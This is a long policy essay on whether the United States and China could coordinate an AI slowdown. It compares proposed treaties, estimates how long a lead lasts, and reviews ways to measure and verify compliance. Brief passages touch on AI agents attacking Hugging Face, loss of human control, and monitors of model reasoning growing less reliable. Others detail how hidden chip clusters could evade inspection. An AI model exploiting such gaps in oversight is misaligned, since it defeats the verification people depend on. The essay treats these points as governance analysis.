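### Whether China would continue

Chinese leaders have said much more about controlling AI than about slowing it. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said at the September summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 also asked developers to keep AI under human control, and it objected to blocs and technology barriers that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but neither he nor Xi offered to limit how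 fast Chinese companies advance.

The Chinese government can restrict AI development when it wants to. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company needs a security assessment before it offers the public a chatbot that could sway opinion. But the rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so they restrict releases much more than research.

Chinese companies have ambitious plans for AI but have also made a few conditional promises about safety. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his goal was artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba is pursuing superintelligence. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.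 Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, also helped write the 2024 red line against AI that improves itself without human approval.

China would probably continue if the United States slowed down alone, because it has made no commitment that would stop it. Its response to an offer to slow down together is much less certain. The likelihood that China would continue after a unilateral slowdown is therefore at least as good a reason to seek an agreement as it is to race.

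### How long a lead would last

American developers are roughly six months ahead of Chinese ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, also put the American lead at about six months.

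Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both are progressing at the same speed. If the United States then halves its speed and China does not slow down, the American lead shrinks gradually and disappears after a year, when American developers have made six months' worth of progress and Chinese developers twelve. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months if the leader slows to a fraction *s* of its former speed and the other country does not slow down.

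If the United States leads China by six months, it can delay frontier AI development by at most six months before China catches up. It could stop completely for six months or go at half speed for a year, and the delay would be the same. A longer delay would require slowing China as well.

If the United States slowed its AI development, China's would to some extent slow automatically, because Chinese developers get part of their progress by copying American models and methods. Suppose both countries start at speed 1, and a share *c* of the follower's speed comes from copying. If the leader slows to speed *s*, the follower slows to 1 − *c* + *cs*, and a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/((1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)) months. The table shows how long a six-month lead would last.

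| Leader's speed | Follower copies nothing | Half of its speed comes from copying | Two-thirds comes from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 48 months | 72 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

Copying also stops helping once the follower catches up. A developer that gets half its speed from copying can catch a leader moving at half speed, but it would not pull ahead, because its own research is no faster than the leader's.

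Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on copying. Kokotajlo guesses that AI research with a tenth of the computing power would go about a third as fast. By that guess, if Chinese developers had a tenth of America's computing power and still kept pace, something else would have to account for two-thirds of their speed, which could be copying, better methods of their own, or chips that outsiders have not counted.

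In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have world-class talent but too little compute, and that they have stayed close to American labs by exploiting loopholes in US export controls. Anthropic would benefit from tighter controls on its competitors, but one of those competitors has made a similar point. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. If they are right, closing the loopholes would preserve more of the American lead during a slowdown.

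### What the lead is worth

A six-month lead matters more if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Kokotajlo thinks getting from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take a few months to a year. A country with a six-month lead could then reach superintelligence while its rival was at most halfway there, and people who want to race fear that their own country would be the one behind. Anthropic points out that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and strengthen its army. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

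Others doubt that anyone has worked out what winning would bring. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, after 2021 and 2022, Americans worried less about anyone misusing advanced AI and more about China misusing it, since China might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". The United States then imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022. Calling the advantages unspecified is a fair criticism, because a government can't weigh an advantage against a danger without knowing what the advantage is.

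Suppose a slowdown reduced the chance of a global catastrophe from 10 to 7 percent, but raised the chance that China built superintelligence first from 20 to 30 percent. The slowdown would be worthwhile if the catastrophe were more than about 3.3 times as bad as China coming first. Someone who thinks permanent Chinese dominance would be a tenth as bad as extinction should therefore accept the trade, but not someone who thinks it would be nearly as bad. A government that slowed down only a little, and sped up again before losing its lead, might hardly raise China's chances.

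A large lead also brings dangers. Kokotajlo expects China and Russia to worry that an American superintelligence could undermine their governments or assassinate their leaders. He ranks another world war third among the problems superintelligence could cause, after loss of control and concentration of power. A lead is less valuable than it appears if rivals would attack whoever was about to win.

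### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on because neither country wanted to give that decision to AI.

Under Trump, US and Chinese teams discussed AI again in trade consultations shortly before the September summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

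The United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but they describe the dialogue somewhat differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, wrote of exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

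Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would advance when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. He expected the countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

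Even a basic communication channel between the US and China could be valuable. If agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning could have prevented that mistake. But a warning would not slow AI development, and neither government has publicly offered to discuss a limit on its speed.

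### Designs for an agreement

Three proposals go further than the current talks. Amodei describes a series of increasingly ambitious agreements that governments could pursue as far as trust allows. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026, would let progress continue slowly and in public (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*).

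| | Amodei's ladder | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Ban dangerous uses, and eventually limit the speed of self-improving AI | Halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades | Reach superintelligence slowly, around 2040 |
| Who must join | Democracies, then China | The United States and China, then nearly every country | The United States, China and the countries that make chips |
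| What members gain | More safety for a small loss of advantage | Safety, supervised compute, help with costs | Safety and a share in frontier research |
| What outsiders face | Export controls | No chips, trade bans, sanctions and possibly sabotage | No new chips |

### Amodei's ladder

Amodei would start with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Governments would find it harder to agree on testing every advanced model before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that builds its own successors. ABC News reports that he compares such a limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side with its deterrent. In his view, slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage".

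Free riding is not much of a problem for the least ambitious agreements, such as a ban on AI that would let amateurs make pathogens. No government gains by allowing this, so each has reason to keep the ban whatever the others do. A limit on the pace of AI development is more vulnerable, because a country that ignored it could overtake the ones that obeyed. To guard against this, Amodei proposes continuing to restrict chip exports during negotiations, so that a country that cheated would have less compute.

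Dario Amodei's proposals for American law suggest how strict a limit he has in mind. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic's own trial wait is 14 days. Suppose a developer would otherwise train a new frontier model every six months, and did no work on its successor during the wait. A 90-day wait would cut the developer's speed by a third, and a rival with no limit would close a six-month lead in about 18 months. Closing it would take about two years with a 60-day wait and about seven years with a 14-day wait. The real loss of speed would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models.

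Some critics think such a small limit is hardly worth having. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait, and he thinks the driver should stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the capabilities he fears, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

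China may object to a shared limit on the pace of AI development because American developers would stay ahead and US export controls would remain in place. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles after both had built enormous arsenals. China has less reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place, unless it worries more about losing control of AI than about being behind.

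The Toda Peace Institute accepts Amodei's view of the scale of the danger but calls coordination among democracies only a beginning, because the dangers affect everyone. It would give the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body broader than any one coalition, with the United Nations and regional organisations involved. China might accept such a body more easily, since it resembles what Li proposed. But it would be slower to set up, and a country that wanted no limits could obstruct it from inside.

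### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues think only a halt is safe enough. Their proposed agreement would ban large training runs, require monitoring of AI chips, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the monitoring harder. People could keep using existing AI.

The United States and China would lead the coalition because most frontier developers are there. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the two alone would hold only until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. The coalition would also need the countries that control the chip supply, including Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI processors, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that etch the finest circuits.

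The treaty's proposed governing body has changed between drafts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-member council on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no vetoes. A majority could order an inspection of American data centres over US objections. In the later version, the council starts with only the United States and China. This reflects the distribution of power more realistically, but neither member can outvote the other, so a dispute between them could paralyse the agreement.

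MIRI argues that a country outside a coalition regulating AI could free-ride on the safety that members provided, while its companies could sell more capable AI than the members' companies could. Companies inside the coalition would then press their governments to leave. Members would also have to pay to monitor outsiders, and this burden would be heaviest at the start, when there were few members to share it.

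MIRI proposes giving countries incentives to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work, and poorer countries would get technical help and a discount on the costs. The founders would pay for most of the early monitoring. Countries that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The import ban is well aimed because it takes away the profit from staying outside.

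Countries in the agreement would make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, so a researcher who moved to a country outside it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, so outsiders would have to offer them more money. Nothing the companies have proposed deals as directly with researchers leaving to escape a slowdown. But a ban on teaching and publishing would be very hard to reconcile with American free-speech law.

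Members would first impose sanctions on a country that still tried to build superintelligence, then launch cyberattacks, and then seize or disable its hardware. In extreme cases, they might destroy the hardware. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how to deal with such states. North Korea is a discouraging example because it built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and MIRI believes that one superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. If a nuclear-armed country such as Russia stayed out of the agreement, threats against it would be even less reliable.

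Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI and the United States' lead, hurt financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian power. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet and suggest a staged version that starts with smaller commitments. Amodei rejects any halt. Whether the plan's drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is thought to be fatal. MIRI's estimate is high enough to justify almost any sacrifice, but a government that put the risk at 1 percent might well prefer something milder.

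### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project wrote its plan as a story in which the US government takes its advice. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nothing slowed development, but a deal between the major powers delays it until 2040.

The group presents the American government's options roughly in order of speed. Under Plan D, the United States races. Under Plan C, it slows down by a few months and stays ahead of China. Plan B adds measures to slow China, from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes. Plan S would "shut it all down", much as MIRI wants. Plan A, which the group prefers, is a verified slowdown in which several countries advance together.

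Plan A depends on openness. New AI chips would go to data centres that inspectors from several countries could monitor, and developers would publish all the research and training they did there. Ordinary customers' conversations with AI would stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights". He thinks this would help scientists everywhere find flaws in how developers train their models, and would make it harder for a company to give a chatbot a secret political agenda.

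Members other than the United States would gain far more from Plan A than from the other two designs. Kokotajlo points out that power over AI is about to become concentrated in the United States, and that a few Chinese companies close behind are "cold comfort" to India. Under Plan A, companies in many countries would learn the leaders' methods and catch up. American developers would therefore give up more than under the other designs, because they would have to share the knowledge that investors are paying for. Anyone who believes that an American lead protects the world from authoritarian AI would see sharing it as a surrender.

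Publishing everything would also help free riders, because a country outside the deal could read the research without accepting any of the rules. The country would need chips to use the research on a large scale, so the plan works only if members control where new chips go. Even then, a government with a large stock of older chips could benefit from the published methods.

Another acknowledged weakness of the plan is that ten years of cautious growth would leave the world with many more data centres. If the deal then collapsed, perhaps over Taiwan, everyone could race much faster than today. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calls this build-up "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that 100 times as much compute would make AI research about ten times as fast. If going from full automation to superintelligence would otherwise take a year, it would then take about five weeks.

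His remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres they had built under it and return to roughly the computing power they had at the start. He regards this as a fail-safe and thinks Plan A could go ahead without it, but at greater risk. It might make a crisis worse, though, because a government that expected the deal to fail would have a reason to destroy its rival's data centres before losing its own.

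Kokotajlo doubts the order of events in the story, where American law doesn't change in any important way until there is a deal with China. He now thinks that strict domestic rules would make a deal more likely and might be easier to achieve than the deal itself. This contradicts the usual demand that China commit first. The worked example above suggests that the United States could go first for a while without falling behind, since a six-month lead gives it a year at half speed to find out whether China will follow.

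### Ratification and later governments

A US president could join one of these agreements through a treaty approved by two-thirds of the senators present, an ordinary law passed by both chambers, or an executive agreement signed on the president's own authority. An incident channel needs only the president's signature. A limit on frontier AI probably needs congressional approval, partly because a 1961 statute requires a treaty or new legislation for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way, though lawyers would dispute whether a general-purpose model is an armament.

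Senate approval would only loosely bind later presidents. In 2018 Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, which President Obama had never submitted as a treaty, and in 2019 he left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Such a law would also continue to restrict American developers after a president had left the treaty, until Congress repealed it. But an administration that opposed the law could enforce it half-heartedly.

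In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it would not refuse one that Xi wanted. Ratification would therefore be quick, but it would give little assurance that China would comply, since no court or opposition party could hold the leadership to its promise. An agreement that ran from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and probably a change of leader in China, where Xi will turn 87 in 2040.

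MIRI's coalition needs Taiwan, but Beijing regards it as part of China and would not sign a treaty that recognised it as a state. Neither legislature can solve this problem. But Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" rather than as a state, and it could perhaps join an AI agreement in a similar form.

Later governments are more likely to keep an agreement if leaving gains them little. MIRI's draft would require a departing member to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to spend a year disabling its own computers first. Plan A would at least take away the newest data centres. Under a simple speed limit, a country that left would gain only the time it took the others to notice and speed up too. With a 90-day wait for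 each new model, it could save three months per model, which might tempt a country two months behind but not one a year behind.

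## Measuring the pace of AI development and checking compliance

An agreement to limit the pace of AI development must restrict something that people other than the developer can observe, or the other parties won't be able to tell when a country or company has broken it. Road speed limits work because drivers have speedometers and the police have radar. AI developers have several rough measures of their own speed, but outsiders can see few of them.

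### Six things an agreement could limit

| Quantity | What it captures | What it misses | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of a training run | Better methods and data | The developer, its cloud provider, inspectors with access to records |
| Research compute | Experiments, and research by AI agents | The quality of the ideas | The developer and any evaluators it admits |
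| Number of chips | The most computing anyone could do | What the chips are doing | Chip makers and data-centre owners; other governments in part |
| Test scores | What a finished model can do | Abilities nobody tests for | Anyone who can use the model |
| Prediction error on unseen text | The strength of a model after its first stage of training | Later training | The developer |
| Share of research done by AI | How close research is to running without people | How much faster it goes as a result | The developer and any evaluators it admits |

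Training compute is the usual measure of the pace of AI development, partly because a large training run leaves records. But a company could keep every run under a compute cap and use its remaining computers to look for better methods, which would make the next run more productive.

A limit on research compute would address this. Tadepalli (2026) argues for one in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, using a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this model, halving a company's research compute slows its progress by about 27 percent. If AI agents quadrupled the amount of research labour, progress would be 2.1 times as fast, and the company would have to give up about 82 percent of its research compute to return to its old speed. Tadepalli assumes these exponents but says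 his conclusion does not depend on them. Compliance would be hard to check because an agent doing research and an agent serving a customer can run on the same chips, and only the company knows which is which.

Chips are the easiest of the six for outsiders to count, but a developer's compute can grow even if the total number of chips doesn't. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. A developer could therefore double its compute by outbidding other users for existing chips.

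Whether AI progress appears to have sped up depends on the test used to measure it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to write working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. A company could similarly stay below a limit on test scores by not training its models for what the test measures. It could also keep its best model in-house so that nobody else could test it.

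### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Five days after Amodei called for pacing in September, his company, Anthropic, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that Anthropic distinguishes between AI that collaborates with researchers and AI that leads, for example by deciding the direction of the research.

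Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). But AI-driven research used only about 12 percent of the company's research compute in one week of July, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026). If an agreement had limited "AI's share of research" to 20 percent, Anthropic would have been over the limit when measured by the work Claude led, but under it when measured by compute.

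OpenAI's main disclosure, made in November, was about pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's private code, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the right token. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability reaches about 50 percent, but he does not know what they will be.

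Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and estimated that the slope changed in February 2026. Since then, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as before. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate of 0.022 a year, but less than five months at the new rate of 0.156.

The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, on computers it already had. If so, much of the drop is a one-off. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Results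 from a few more OpenAI models, and comparable curves from other developers, would help settle the question.

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects those monitors to become less reliable.

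Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and explaining why loss is a poor basis for a limit. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. The companies also divide text into tokens differently (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. Suppose two models find a passage equally predictable, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, although it predicts the passage no better than the first.

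An outside evaluator could partly solve this problem by keeping one secret text, scoring every company's models on it, and dividing each score by the number of characters instead of tokens. A model whose training data happened to resemble the text would still score better than it should.

Kaplan's objection about later training is harder to answer. Reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress, but loss does not measure its effects. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a third model, o3, also has about the same loss and scores 149. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so a limit on loss alone would have allowed nearly all of that period's progress. Kaplan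 warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Companies could also use the delay to improve their training methods, and then advance faster once they were allowed to continue.

The companies also differ on what a limit should do. Pachocki's limit would be a ceiling, which could hold developers back for years if nobody reached the milestone. Amodei's would be a waiting period before a new model may help build better ones. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports Amodei's view that even Anthropic's 14-day trial is enough to prevent the tightest form of self-improvement, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. A waiting period never stops progress, but compliance with it is easier to define, because an evaluator needs to know only when a model finished training and when researchers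 first used it.

Both companies have therefore given rivals information they used to keep secret, but readers mostly have to trust that it is accurate. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier, while Kaplan's post calls for evaluators inside the companies.

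### How a fixed compute threshold loses force

Suppose training methods become *g* times as efficient each year, so that a developer can match this year's model next year with 1/*g* of the compute. A cap on training compute must then fall by a factor of *g* to the power *t* after *t* years to hold capability constant. At *g* = 3, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to a third after one year and to a ninth, about 1.1 × 10²⁴, after two. If nobody lowered the cap, developers could after two years legally train models as capable as those that used to take 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

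The usual estimates of *g* are close to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 3, and Amodei guessed 4 in 2025.

A small experiment points to a lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute required by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

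| Source of the estimate | *g* | Cap after two years | Cap after five years | Time for the compute needed to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han's experiment | 1.9 | 1/3.5 | 1/24 | 7.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 2.8 | 1/8 | 1/181 | 4.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 1/9 | 1/243 | 4.2 years |
| Amodei | 4 | 1/16 | 1/1,024 | 3.3 years |

Patel and Han's result may be low because their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of a 10²⁵ cap. Many improvements help large models much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* If this explains the result, a very low cap might lose its effect more slowly than a high one, because developers below it could not benefit fully from methods that need scale.

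*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a far higher estimate. It measures how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that someone else already has, which is the rate that matters for a threshold. But one critic pointed out that the method gives individual results ranging from about 1.2 to more than 19,000, so the 60 figure deserves little weight.

A more serious worry is that *g* has risen since these estimates. AP (2026) reported a METR estimate that Anthropic's AI development had doubled in speed in a year. If efficiency gains also doubled in speed, each year would bring two years' worth of gains, *g* would rise from 3 to 9, and a cap would have to fall to 1/81 of its original level after two years. The sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss cannot be converted directly into a value of *g*, because larger computers also reduce the loss.

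An agreement could cut the threshold automatically each year, say to a third of its previous level, and let technical staff correct it when they had better measurements. That would be much safer than a fixed threshold, but each cut would bring more companies and smaller data centres under the rules.

### Four ways to check compliance

Inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones, and make sure that nobody uses known chips to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements and judge that governments could already track new chips and monitor known ones. Finding hidden chips remains the problem, and it gets harder as the threshold falls.

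**Chip records** would track each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. This is feasible because few companies are involved. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A register would disclose how much compute each company and country had, possibly including military compute, but not what they used it for.

The method is nearly ready for new chips but much less so for those already sold. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners and another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI had located far fewer chips than it had traced to owners. It had identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Intelligence agencies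 could presumably find more.

**Data-centre inspection** starts with satellites, which can reliably identify sites that use more than about 10 megawatts by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that size, the smaller a data centre is, the harder it is to tell from other buildings, and inspectors would depend on electricity records, tips and the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice.

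Inside a registered site, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras and measure the chips' power use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and running one. They could also check a company's account of a training run by repeating part of it. The company would save copies of the model at intervals, and the inspectors would train from one copy with the declared data and code to see whether they got the next. If they still could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

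Repeating a training run exposes a developer's most valuable secrets, including its data, code and model weights. Researchers have proposed cryptographic proofs and sealed computers that would confirm the result without revealing those secrets, but these are less mature than cameras and site visits. In August 2026, IFP was still recommending that the US government and industry form a consortium to develop such tools, offer prizes for them and build the first fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute without the other country's help, which would be useful even without an agreement.

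**Resident evaluators** can see what chip records and cameras cannot, such as research plans and how much of the work AI does. They already work in Anthropic and OpenAI, on the terms described earlier, but they may be unable to publish the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain which depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR itself found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

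That may be good enough between American companies that all trust METR. It would not satisfy the Chinese government, and neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's evaluators read its companies' research plans. A joint team might work if it reported only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether a company had exceeded a limit.

**Staff reporting** relies on people who would work on a secret project to reveal it. An agreement could require countries to protect employees who report violations, give them a confidential channel to inspectors, and let inspectors interview researchers. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protection. Staff reporting is inexpensive and exposes few secrets if the reports go to a small office instead of the press. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of frontier developers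 who report catastrophic risks.

Staff reports are least dependable in countries that would treat reporting as treason, which is also where they are most needed. Small projects also have fewer people who might report a violation. As AI agents take over more of the research, even a large project could have few human witnesses.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

In a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and colleagues combine a low compute cap with nearly all of these checks. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute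 a dangerous model would need, and setting the limit too high could be fatal.

Members would then have to account for their chips. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move to a monitored facility. Factories would report new chips, and inspectors would track them to their destination. At the monitored facilities, inspectors would mainly have to distinguish running existing models, which the agreement permits, from training new ones. The United States and China could each use their own methods, as well as the shared institution, to verify the other's compliance.

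The limit of 16 chips is justified by how quickly a slightly larger cluster could reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second when it trains at low precision, so 16 of them would need about two years. A hundred would need less than four months and would use about 100 kilowatts, a hundredth of what satellites can reliably detect. A site just large enough for satellites to detect could break the training limit in 28 hours.

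Better methods would weaken the draft's thresholds too. At *g* = 3, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the 10²⁴ limit after about 15 months. After 4.2 years, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that took 10²⁴ at the start. A hundred hidden H100s could finish that run in just over a day.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds become less effective in this way, and they would let members change them. The draft's ban on research that leads towards superintelligence would also reduce *g*. If the ban cut *g* from 3 to 1.3, the hundredfold gain would take about 18 years instead of 4.2. But the ban is the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a few people can work on better training methods with a whiteboard and fewer than 16 chips. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and informers, and the agreement would last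 longest if very few researchers wanted to break it.

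## Why many people distrust or oppose a coordinated slowdown

A coordinated slowdown needs the consent of people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, whether going slower would help, and whether those asking for it are honest. Disagreement on any one of these can keep a country or company from signing an agreement, and inspectors can check compliance but can't give it a reason to sign. One developer that races because it sees little danger can also give its rivals a reason to race.

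President Trump raised all three doubts in one conversation with reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026 (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said the warnings concerned "things that won't happen", that "whoever wins AI wins", and that unnamed "negative forces" were behind the warnings.

### Whether powerful AI is near or very dangerous

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that AI does not require drastic measures. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without escaping human control. They think both optimists and pessimists are wrong to treat AI as something like a separate species.

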